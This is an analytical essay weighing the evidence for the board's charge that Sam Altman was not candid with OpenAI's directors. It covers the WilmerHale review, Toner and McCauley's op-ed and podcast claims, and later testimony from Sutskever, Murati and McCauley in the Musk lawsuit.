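Axios reported that Altman's critics had hoped WilmerHale would examine his past conduct thoroughly, but as the inquiry went on they began to worry that employees who feared reprisals might not speak openly without a promise of confidentiality. *An OA update*, a forum post written as the review was ending, relayed a secondhand claim that the investigators were offering no confidentiality and were examining only the firing. This is hearsay, but nothing on the public record contradicts it, since OpenAI has not published the terms on which witnesses spoke.

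OpenAI's own description partly supports the complaint about scope. The company wrote that the committee had hired WilmerHale to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman, which is a narrower task than assessing whether Altman had been honest over his years as chief executive. But it also wrote that the lawyers had pursued issues they found themselves, beyond those raised with the old board.

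Mowshowitz makes a harsher charge, calling the investigation "mostly fake". He reads the New Yorker article as showing that the inquiry concentrated on possible crimes and that its overseers were looking for a way to "acquit" Altman and get back to normal. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Dozens of interviews and 30,000 documents represent real work, and a committee that only wanted to clear Altman had no need to announce that the directors who dismissed him had described their reasons accurately. But if WilmerHale was looking mainly for crimes, its finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" would tell us very little about his candor, because most of the ways a chief executive can keep information from his board are legal.

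### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's bylaws and Toner's own statements support several of the findings, including that the board had the power to dismiss Altman and that it did not conduct a full inquiry. The finding that matters most to Altman's reputation is that his conduct did not mandate removal. It is also the hardest to test, because OpenAI has not disclosed which incidents WilmerHale considered, what the firm concluded about each, or how serious it thought misconduct would have to be before a board had to act.

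In July 2025, a federal magistrate judge in Musk's lawsuit, Thomas Hixson, ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's brief dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). The order and the depositions let Musk's lawyers examine the events without relying on WilmerHale's conclusions.

The trial did not test those conclusions. In March 2026 the judge partly granted Musk's request to exclude evidence on the WilmerHale investigation (Atkins, 2026, *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*). Witnesses could still mention the review to a limited extent. Musk had argued that the findings were hearsay, that they would unfairly prejudice the jury, and that OpenAI had been selective about what it disclosed and what it kept privileged. His objection is understandable, because a jury might have given great weight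 to a favourable verdict from a famous law firm, and his lawyers had no full report with which to challenge it.

Shareholders may eventually have a better chance of seeing the records behind the review. Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, investors could demand those records under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which gives shareholders a right to inspect certain company records. They would have to piece together WilmerHale's reasoning from whatever notes, minutes and emails survive.

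## What did Toner and McCauley argue in The Economist?

Toner and McCauley (2024) first set out their reasons at length in an op-ed, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. They urged governments to regulate AI companies and offered their own experience as evidence. The Economist published the op-ed on 26 May, two days before the release of Toner's podcast interview.

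McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021. Both were "cautiously optimistic" at the time that OpenAI's approach to self-governance could be a blueprint for other companies. They used "self-governance" to mean that a company restrains itself through its own structure, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, instead of answering to a regulator.

### The argument

1. OpenAI was the best case. If any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, "it would have been OpenAI".
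2. "Long-standing patterns" in Altman's behavior increasingly limited the board's ability to uphold the mission.
3. The board dismissed him to save the structure, and failed.
4. Self-governance therefore "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", at OpenAI or elsewhere.
5. So governments must start building effective regulation now.

The case against Altman and the case for regulation can easily be separated. Someone could think Altman was honest and still want governments to regulate AI, or believe every charge against him and conclude only that OpenAI needed a different chief executive.

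### The charges against Altman

Toner and McCauley wrote in their own names that they believed Altman's behavior had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and of the company's internal safety protocols.

Toner and McCauley attributed the harsher charges to senior leaders, whom they did not name. They wrote that these leaders had privately told the board that Altman created a "toxic culture of lying" and that some of his behavior could be "characterized as psychological abuse", according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). At least one executive, Sutskever, had used similar language in writing. One of his memos opens with a list of Altman's alleged habits, and the first item is "Lying", according to the newsletter Tech Brew.

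As directors, Toner and McCauley knew first-hand whether the board could follow what the company was doing. Neither worked there, so they relied on the executives to learn what it was like inside. A "culture of lying" also differs from the board's complaint in November, which was about what Altman told the directors. A chief executive might mislead his staff and still be honest with his board, though directors who heard reports of this would have good reason to doubt what he told them too.

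Toner and McCauley gave no dated incident and identified no decision or safety protocol that Altman had kept from them. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a skeptical forum post, points out that they also left out Altman's alleged claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as lack of space in an article about regulation, but readers still had nothing they could check.

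### The outside review and events after Altman's return

Toner and McCauley also complained about the outside review by WilmerHale. They wrote that OpenAI had "relayed few specifics" to justify the conclusion that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, and had not given the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. They seem not to have known that there was no written report to release, though both had given evidence to WilmerHale.

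The forum post calls this complaint ironic because the board had itself refused to give details in November. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the op-ed, which gives just as few specifics. But the directors' silence in November didn't justify OpenAI's silence in March. If anything, employees had a stronger claim to an explanation after four months without one.

Toner and McCauley also wrote that developments since Altman's return "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance": his reinstatement to the board and "the departure of senior safety-focused talent".

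The departures were recent. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people, had left that month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever resigned the same week but wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues.

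Departing employees' praise for OpenAI was weak evidence at the time, because under its exit agreements, people who criticized the company after leaving could lose shares they had already earned. Leike's criticism therefore deserves more weight than Sutskever's praise. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that the provision should never have been in its documents.

Still, nothing that happened in May 2024 can show what Altman told his board before November 2023. Leike complained that safety work had lost out to products, but a chief executive can make that choice while being entirely open about it. Toner and McCauley cited the departures only as a bad sign for OpenAI's future, which is a reasonable use of that evidence.

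### Can one failure support a general conclusion?

One company's failure would normally prove little about the rest, so Toner and McCauley argued that OpenAI had the best chance of governing itself. If self-governance failed there, it couldn't be relied on elsewhere. That conclusion holds only if OpenAI really was the best case, and if profit incentives caused the failure rather than flaws in how OpenAI had set up its own governance.

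Toner and McCauley concluded that mechanisms like OpenAI's nonprofit control and limit on investors' profits "will not suffice" even "with every advantage", although the structure looked strong on paper. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes the passage.

"Every advantage" is an exaggeration, though. Toner herself described the chief executive as the board's "main conduit to the company". Another company could give its board a source of information that didn't depend on its chief executive.

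It was also unclear who could hold OpenAI to its mission if the board failed. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024), published two months before the op-ed, examined this problem through Musk's lawsuit. It was doubtful that the "founding agreement" Musk relied on was a contract, and the promise to develop AGI for the public benefit "when applicable" was flexible at best. The article concluded that an enforceable social purpose is very hard to build. That supports Toner and McCauley's distrust of self-governance, but it suggests that OpenAI's version had a design weakness as well as too much financial pressure on it.

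Many people thought the directors had simply botched the dismissal. *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*, a commentary from the business school IMD written that week, found "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair. According to the forum post, the board had the power to fire Altman but lost because it "didn't make a persuasive case" to the people it needed.

*OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* describes a kinder view from Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI. He thought the directors meant well and that their decision was wrong but not so unreasonable. But once they had decided to dismiss Altman, they owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation. If the directors failed because they prepared poorly, the lesson is that boards should prepare better, and self-governance might work next time.

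Toner and McCauley did not address this objection in the op-ed. Toner came closest to answering it on the podcast, where she attributed the staff revolt partly to money and fear. The two could also point to the word "reliably", since they had claimed only that self-governance can't be counted on, not that it always fails. A safeguard isn't reliable if it works only when four directors handle a crisis almost perfectly while the largest investor is offering jobs to the entire staff.

 

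This is a decent answer, and the events of that weekend mostly support it. A charity with no investors would not have faced the job offers or a possible investor lawsuit. But the directors never tried a well-explained dismissal, so nobody knows whether the same pressure would have defeated one.

The link between profit and Altman's alleged behavior is weaker. Toner and McCauley blamed his conduct for the decline in oversight, then drew a conclusion about profit incentives without explaining how one led to the other. Chief executives of hospitals and universities can also keep things from their boards, and Altman had told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Commercial pressure may plausibly have made him impatient with a board that could slow him down, but that claim needs its own argument. The evidence about money helps explain why the dismissal failed much more than it explains why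 the board lost trust in him.

### From failed self-governance to regulation

Toner and McCauley accepted that bad government rules could burden smaller companies and hold back competition and innovation. They wanted policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies and to watch for loopholes, "moats" that protect established companies from newcomers, and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. As an example of the risk, Business Insider pointed to a 22-member AI safety advisory board that the Department of Homeland Security had announced a month earlier, whose members included Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Alphabet.

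Toner had been more specific in a talk that April, reported by OODA Loop. She wanted companies to disclose what they were building, what their systems could do and how they were managing the risks. She also wanted outside auditors to check their work, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework". These proposals fit her complaint about Altman, which was that the board could not find out what it needed to know, because an auditor would not have to rely on a chief executive's account.

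However, information alone may not be enough. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, and a regulator that only receives disclosures has less power than the board did. California and New York have since passed such disclosure laws. Both states require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their capabilities, but neither lets regulators halt a release, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

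The case for regulation doesn't depend on the charges against Altman. Lostri and colleagues also concluded from OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 that regulation was needed, when almost nothing was known about what he had told the board. In May 2023, Altman himself told senators that he favored creating an agency to license the most powerful AI systems and requiring independent audits. More recently, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation and "more than voluntary commitments" in its *AI policy window*.

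OpenAI and its former directors now largely agree on the need for regulation. They may still differ over who should shape it, since OpenAI is promoting its own blueprint for the rules, while Toner and McCauley warned lawmakers to keep their distance from companies in its position. Their agreement on regulation has no bearing on whether the charges against Altman are true.

### What the op-ed added to the November statement

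In November the board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid and that this hindered its work. Toner and McCauley now said that the problem was long-standing, that it had affected oversight of key decisions and safety protocols, and that senior leaders had brought their own complaints to the board. They also described the dismissal as an attempt to preserve the nonprofit's control of the company.

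The reference to safety protocols drew the quickest response. Four days later, Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that the review had not found that safety concerns led to Altman's dismissal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

In the op-ed, Toner and McCauley attributed the word "lying" to the unnamed senior leaders and still did not say themselves that Altman had lied to the board. Two days later, on the podcast, Toner used the word herself and gave examples.

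## Which examples did Toner give on the podcast, and how well has each held up?

In her interview on The TED AI Show, released on 28 May 2024, Toner gave four examples of Altman's lack of candor:

- The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.
- Altman didn't tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.
- He gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.
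- He lied to other directors in order to push her off the board.

Altman has more or less accepted the facts about ChatGPT and the fund, and he has an innocent explanation for both. The charges about safety and about Toner's board seat are more serious, and much more evidence supports both now than in 2024.

Before giving her examples, Toner said that Altman had for years made it hard for the board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying". But she used the word "lying" for only one of the four examples, the one about her board seat, so listeners had to judge for themselves how bad the others were.

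The show sent Altman a transcript shortly before releasing the episode and invited him to respond. Bret Taylor replied instead, without discussing any of the four examples. The next day Altman told an interviewer that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. The remark appears in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, the skeptical forum post that goes through her claims one at a time. When Altman discussed ChatGPT, he disputed only how much the omission mattered, although his remark about Toner's recollection sounds like a denial of the facts.

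### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner accused Altman of withholding news of the launch from the board, not of saying anything false about it. She repeated the story under oath and added that she was "used to" the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

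Toner must have meant mainly the outside directors when she said "the board", because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors with senior jobs at the company and presumably knew. Sutskever could also have told the others, although keeping the board informed was Altman's job.

Altman replied that ChatGPT was a low-key research release and that GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had been available for about eight months. He also said he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. He and Toner could both be right, because the board could have discussed a plan at length without being told that ChatGPT was about to launch.

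There is good evidence that OpenAI expected little from the launch. Bloomberg News' *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) called it "relatively quiet". The Atlantic, which the forum post quotes, reported that many employees didn't notice it, including some who worked on safety. Those who did know had a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Almost nobody at OpenAI thought the product was important, so Altman can hardly have concealed its importance.

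The forum writer argues that the omission would be a big deal only if the board had set a clear expectation and Altman had broken it, and no such expectation is public. That test is fair for misconduct but a little strict for candor, because directors shouldn't have to list in advance everything they'd like to hear about. GPT-3.5 was already available, but people had been using it through an interface for programmers, whereas anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT. A board responsible for ensuring that the technology benefited humanity might well have wanted to know about that.

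Still, this is the weakest of the four examples as evidence of dishonesty, because a busy, honest chief executive could easily have failed to mention a small research release. It is better evidence of how little the outside directors heard. Toner's remark that she was used to it suggests that the board was routinely not told about such things, and that she remembered this case because of what ChatGPT became.

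### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner said Altman hadn't told the board he owned the fund, even though he was "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. She was therefore accusing him of misleading the directors about his financial interest as well as withholding information.

OpenAI explained the ownership in February 2024, three months before the podcast. It said that it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the easiest way to get started quickly, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. Altman gave up ownership that spring. The forum writer points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating OpenAI when the company made this statement, so lying would have been risky. I see no good reason to doubt the explanation.

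OpenAI explained why Altman owned the fund and denied that he profited from it, but Toner's complaint was that he hadn't told the directors. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* retells Keach Hagey's account of how they found out. In the summer of 2023, one director learned by chance of something odd about where the fund's money was going. The board then took months to discover that Altman owned the fund, which held $175 million according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. If the arrangement was as innocent as OpenAI says, he could easily have explained it to the board.

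Toner's claim that Altman "constantly" denied having a financial interest is harder to support. The forum writer looked for a public example and found none. The closest was Altman's statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true. Toner may have been thinking of what Altman told directors privately, but she didn't give an example on the podcast.

Altman's independence mattered in practice because the terms OpenAI announced in 2019 barred directors with a financial stake from voting on some conflicts between investors and the mission. The directors needed to know about the fund to decide whether those terms applied to him, though they might well have decided that the terms didn't apply.

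### The safety processes

The vaguest of the four examples Toner gave on the podcast was that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the "small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. She said this made it basically impossible for the directors to know how well those processes were working or what might need to change.

Toner didn't name a process, give a date or repeat anything Altman had said. By her account he misled the directors, but she didn't say that he knew the information was wrong. The forum writer reasonably concluded that the claim could be a big deal but that she had given no details to assess.

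Hagey supplied some details in 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models and features before release. In the winter of 2022, when OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but not yet released it, Altman told the directors that this board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, according to the summary of Hagey's account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

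TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) adds that she found out by asking for the documentation. The retelling contains several errors, including McCauley's name, so this detail needs some caution, though it is plausible. McCauley's deposition also supports the claim that the safety board had not approved all three.

If this account is right, what Altman told the board was false, but whether he lied depends on what he knew. It's believable that someone on his staff told him all three enhancements had passed, or that the reviewers raised no objection to the other two and he took that for approval.

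Neither reflects very well on him, though. Being wrong about two approvals out of three is a large error, and it concerned features that people at the two companies already considered controversial, for which the review mattered most. A chief executive should make sure that a safety check has been completed before telling his directors that it has.

The error was especially damaging because the directors couldn't test GPT-4 themselves and decide whether a new feature was dangerous. TBPN Digest describes Toner and McCauley as frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge the risks. They could ask whether qualified people had reviewed the feature and approved it, but if they couldn't trust the answer, they had no practical way to oversee safety short of requesting the documents every time. Toner presumably meant this when she said it was impossible to know how well the processes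 worked.

#### The test in India

In April 2026, The New Yorker reported more about a second safety incident, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. As McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. The employee meant Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4, which Altman had not mentioned in many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

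If Altman knew about the test when he briefed the directors, he withheld it from them. He may also have misled them. TBPN Digest places the Indian test at around the same time as his claim about the three approvals. A director who hears that the joint safety board has approved some new features will naturally assume that the two companies wait for its approval. If Altman knew that Microsoft had just gone ahead without it, he left the directors with a false idea of how well the process worked.

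In Altman's defense, Microsoft ran the test. He may have considered the breach Microsoft's problem, or thought it too small to report to the board. Mowshowitz thinks it was far from small. He argues that the test of the chatbot, which became known as Sydney, plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs because the results ended up in later models' training data. That is speculative, but the directors' complaint doesn't depend on it. They were responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety processes, and Microsoft had bypassed one of the few that existed.

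Hilton's remark is useful because he wasn't one of the directors who dismissed Altman. However, he was describing how people treated the skipped review and wasn't in a position to know everything Altman had told the board. McCauley is the main witness on that point.

#### How strong the evidence is now

Murati has since testified about a third incident, in which Altman told her that the legal team had excused a new model from safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Toner alleged that Altman misinformed the board, so his statement to an executive isn't an example of what she alleged. But the incident makes an honest mistake about the GPT-4 approvals somewhat less likely, because in both cases he was supposedly wrong about whether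 a model or feature had met a safety requirement.

Toner spoke of "multiple occasions". The public now knows of one false statement to the board and one omission, which is a bit less than she claimed. Much of this evidence comes, directly or through reporters, from people who voted to dismiss Altman. But her charge is far better supported than it was in 2024, when nobody outside the company could have checked it.

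OpenAI and Microsoft could probably settle whether the safety board had approved three enhancements or only one, since a formal safety board normally keeps a record of what it approves. That record wouldn't establish what Altman believed when he spoke to the directors.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and others published a paper for policymakers that seemed critical of OpenAI and more positive about its competitor Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time over the data it had used to build its products, and Altman was unhappy with her. Toner said on the podcast that the problem was that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to get her removed. She said the paper's content had nothing to do with his dismissal.

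Altman was entitled to object to Toner's public criticism of the company, and even to ask her fellow directors to replace her, but she complained about how he did it.

The press had already covered the episode in 2023, citing anonymous sources, and the forum post collects their versions. The New York Times reported that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, which McCauley called "absolutely false" when they asked her. According to the Wall Street Journal, he left one director with "a misleading perception" of what another thought. A source told The New Yorker that he played directors off against each other by lying about their opinions. These accounts against Altman differ somewhat on whether he misled his colleagues or lied to them.

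The evidence has since become more specific. According to Mowshowitz, Hagey reports that the director Altman spoke to was Sutskever, and she calls this Altman's most egregious lie. The forum writer's 2024 complaint that McCauley had never publicly confirmed the story was fair at the time, but McCauley has since denied under oath that she thought Toner should leave.

McCauley knows her own opinion best, but she could still have said something critical about the paper that Altman misunderstood or chose to hear as support. I think he more likely exaggerated, since he wanted Toner gone and it helped him if Sutskever believed McCauley agreed. But his motive doesn't prove that he knew the claim was false.

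The forum writer also thought it counted against Toner that at least five members of the new board had presumably read WilmerHale's report and kept Altman as chief executive. That argument is much weaker than it looked in 2024, because WilmerHale never produced a written report and accounts differ on which directors it briefed.

Toner said that all this happened in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about whether to dismiss Altman. So the episode can't have started those talks, though it probably made the directors less willing to wait, because they needed all four of their votes to dismiss him and he was trying to remove one of them. The timing also means that they already distrusted him when they compared notes about what he had said, which may have made them quicker to take a misunderstanding for a lie.

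### Why Toner relied on the pattern

Toner's central claim was that Altman had an innocuous explanation for each of these incidents, and that the directors stopped believing him only after years of this. She said all four who voted to dismiss him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She didn't claim that any one incident justified dismissing him.

Each example is easy to explain innocently. Altman could say that ChatGPT was a minor release, that the fund was in his name for convenience, that somebody misinformed him about the approvals, and that he misunderstood McCauley. A director who hears only one of these explanations has little reason to doubt it, but to believe them all, she has to accept that several unrelated mishaps each left the board with too little information or wrong information.

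Some invented numbers can show how this kind of argument works. Suppose a director thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her chief executive is evasive. She then learns of an incident that is twice as likely under an evasive chief executive as under an honest but careless one. She should now put the chance at about 18 percent, which is too low to justify dismissing anyone. After four such incidents, each no more convincing than the first, she should put it at 64 percent.

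The New Yorker's reporters described the written complaints against Altman in much the same way. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they wrote that the documents they had seen from Sutskever and from Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, contained an accumulation of alleged deceptions but no single piece of conclusive evidence. They said a reader might greet any one of the alleged deceptions "with a shrug" on its own.

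#### Can weak cases add up to a strong one?

The forum writer went through the interview claim by claim, found no conclusive evidence against Altman, and ended up with a slightly better opinion of him than before. He had some sympathy for the argument that the examples formed a pattern, but most of what he found was ambiguous. He would have had much more sympathy if there had been plenty of solid evidence of "medium-grade misconduct".

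This is the best objection to Toner's case. Incidents add up only if each is evidence of dishonesty. If an honest chief executive would have been just as likely to keep quiet about ChatGPT and the fund, those two incidents should not count against Altman. In the invented example, the director would then have two incidents left and a probability of 31 percent.

The incidents also have to be a fair sample of Altman's dealings with the board. Those lasted years, and a search through years of any busy person's conversations could find four omissions or errors. Toner picked the examples, so a listener can't tell how often he kept the directors properly informed. But she couldn't share every example, so the public ones may not be the worst.

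Finally, the incidents have to be reasonably independent. Once the directors suspected Altman, they were likely to interpret whatever he did next less charitably, and each new incident would seem to confirm the ones before it. The forum writer thought it quite possible that a clash of personalities explained most of the breakdown. Hetzner noted in Fortune that Toner's remarks, taken in isolation, could look like bitterness over losing.

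These problems are serious for the ChatGPT and Startup Fund examples, but less so for the other two, which are stronger evidence. If the false claim about the approvals and the false claim about McCauley were each five times as likely to come from an evasive chief executive as from a candid one, the director in the invented example would be 74 percent sure, from those two alone, that the chief executive was evasive. Others will choose different numbers, but Toner's case depends much more on how convincing those two incidents are than on how many others she can add.

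#### What a board needs from its chief executive

There is also a good reply to the objection. The directors had to decide whether they could rely on what Altman would tell them next, and they could do that without proving that he had lied. Toner said it was "completely unworkable" for a board meant to provide independent oversight to distrust its main source of information.

A board is choosing someone to do a job, so it doesn't have to establish what he did or give him the benefit of the doubt, as a court must before punishing him. Similarly, a woman who lives abroad while her house is being renovated doesn't need to prove that her builder lied about the damp. If she keeps hearing from the neighbors about things he should have told her, she can sensibly hire another builder, even if he has a good excuse each time.

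OpenAI's outside directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, about the fund by chance, and about the Indian test from an employee who happened to catch McCauley as she was leaving. Toner found out about the approvals by checking for herself. Whatever his motives, Altman was evidently not a reliable source of information for the directors who were supposed to supervise him.

McCauley made the same point in testimony played at the trial. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified there as an expert on nonprofit governance. He thought a board shouldn't accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information, or the release of a model without a safety review, even if the model later proved safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an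 hour, and he was asked to assume its version of the facts, so his testimony supports this standard for boards but isn't evidence that the charges are true.

But the reply supports a weaker claim than Toner's. An honest but disorganized chief executive would also be an unreliable source of information, and a board might be right to replace him, but it would be wrong to call him a liar. The reply therefore supports the directors' loss of confidence in Altman, while Toner's charge of "outright lying" still needs evidence about what Altman knew.

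The directors' distrust also had to be reasonable. Mowshowitz argues that, if Hagey's facts are right, either the directors had a duty to dismiss Altman or they are lying about what happened. He leaves out the possibility that they sincerely misread a series of mistakes. The approvals and the remark about McCauley make that possibility less plausible.

A board that can't rely on what its CEO tells it might look for better sources of information before dismissing him. It could ask the safety staff to report to it directly, for example, or insist on seeing the safety board's records. Toner said the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes when, in October 2023, two executives told them that Altman would not change.

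Altman himself may have given that view some support. On a tense call after his dismissal, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality," people on the call told The New Yorker. Mowshowitz notes that Altman doesn't recall this but doesn't deny it. It sounds rather like an admission, but a person might also say it when the people who just fired him are asking him to confess.

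### Altman's earlier jobs

Toner ended by saying that this wasn't a new problem for Altman. She claimed that the startup investor Y Combinator had fired him from his previous job, and that managers at Loopt, the company he founded before that, had twice asked its board to dismiss him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, denied that Altman was fired. He said that he and his colleagues had told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. Some readers of the forum post replied that such an ultimatum amounts to a firing, and the Washington Post had reported in 2023, citing three anonymous sources, that Altman was asked to leave. "Fired" is still too strong, because Altman could have kept the job, and Toner would have done better to leave it out. The Loopt story also comes from anonymous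 sources, who gave their accounts more than ten years after the event, and Loopt's board kept Altman as chief executive until the company was sold in 2012.

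## What had OpenAI's own executives told the directors?

In the op-ed, Toner and McCauley relied heavily on what senior executives had told the directors in the autumn of 2023, and Toner did so again on the podcast. The two executives she described were Sutskever and Murati. Both played down their part afterwards, but both have since confirmed much of it under oath. They gave the directors good reason to think that Altman misled people inside the company. But most of the documents came from Murati, and the directors seem to have checked few of the complaints with anyone else.

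### Toner's account of the conversations

Toner said on the podcast that the conversations took place mostly in October 2023, when two executives "suddenly" began describing their own experiences with Altman. They said they couldn't trust him and that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They didn't think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI. They also saw no point in giving him feedback, because they didn't believe he could or would change.

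Toner added that the two executives had "since tried to minimize what they told us". She said that "these were not casual conversations" and that they had sent screenshots and documents of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations".

Toner didn't name the executives, but The New York Times had already done so in March 2024, in an article quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*. The newspaper's anonymous sources said that Murati and Sutskever had both described a hot-and-cold relationship with Altman, who sometimes froze out executives when they didn't support his decisions.

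Sutskever was both one of the two executives who had come forward and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. The two groups therefore included five people in total, though a listener might reasonably have counted six.

### Sutskever's denial and deposition

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, but publicly regretted it three days later and signed the letter demanding Altman's return. When the Times article appeared, Sutskever's lawyer, Alex Weingarten, called claims that Sutskever had approached the board "categorically false".

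Sutskever testified in his deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had discussed Altman's conduct with the three independent directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had then asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote the 52-page memo in response. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

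He sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. He also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman.

Readers of Weingarten's denial would not have guessed that Sutskever had sent the directors 52 pages of complaints. Toner testified that one starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The denial might still be defended as technically true, since the directors had asked for the memo and Sutskever already sat on the board he was supposed to have approached.

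His testimony is fairly credible on what he believed and did, because he had little to gain from it. Heath reported from the court documents that his vested OpenAI shares were worth about $4 billion when the board dismissed Altman. In 2025 he still had a financial interest in the company, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He was not an ally of Toner's either. He thought that publishing her October 2023 paper while she was a director was "not far from obviously inappropriate", and at one point he had supported removing her from the board or asking her to leave.

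However, Sutskever wanted Altman gone before he wrote the memo, and someone in that position tends to notice the incidents that support his view and forget the ones that don't. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that when he testified in person in May 2026, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* put it at "months".

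### Murati's denial and testimony

Murati also responded to the Times article in March 2024. Her lawyer, Marc Axelbaum, said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its actions. He added that she had been "perplexed" by the decision, and that some former directors were trying to shift the blame to her.

Murati was more forthcoming in a message to employees, writing that individual directors had asked her for feedback about Altman and that she had given it, but it was "all feedback Sam already knew". She also described her partnership with him as strong and productive. So she denied seeking his dismissal, but she didn't dispute that she had criticized him to the directors or retract any of the criticism.

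A document shown at the trial partly supports Murati. On 30 September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, she wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently gave it to him. In the passages Field quotes, she complained that "constant panic" about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", and that pressure from above kept changing the company's priorities. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly, because "I don't want to find out from others".

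The quoted passages are about bad management. Murati accused Altman of going behind her back, which is close to a complaint about candor, but she didn't accuse him of lying.

She went further in the deposition played to the jury in May 2026. Asked about Altman's candor and honesty with her by autumn 2023, she answered "Not always", Dupré reported. She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. She said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

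Murati's most specific example was Altman's claim that the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review by the deployment safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

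Murati believed that Altman's statement was untrue, and she had asked Kwon, who was best placed to know. But she described the conflict between Altman's and Kwon's accounts as "misalignment", a much milder word than "lying", which Sutskever used in his memo. Her testimony is good evidence that Altman told her something false about a safety requirement and weaker evidence that he knew it was false, because he may have misunderstood Kwon or heard what he wanted to hear.

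#### Did she want Altman removed?

Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which matches her denial in 2024. Two directors remember her views differently. Toner said that both executives had thought Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported.

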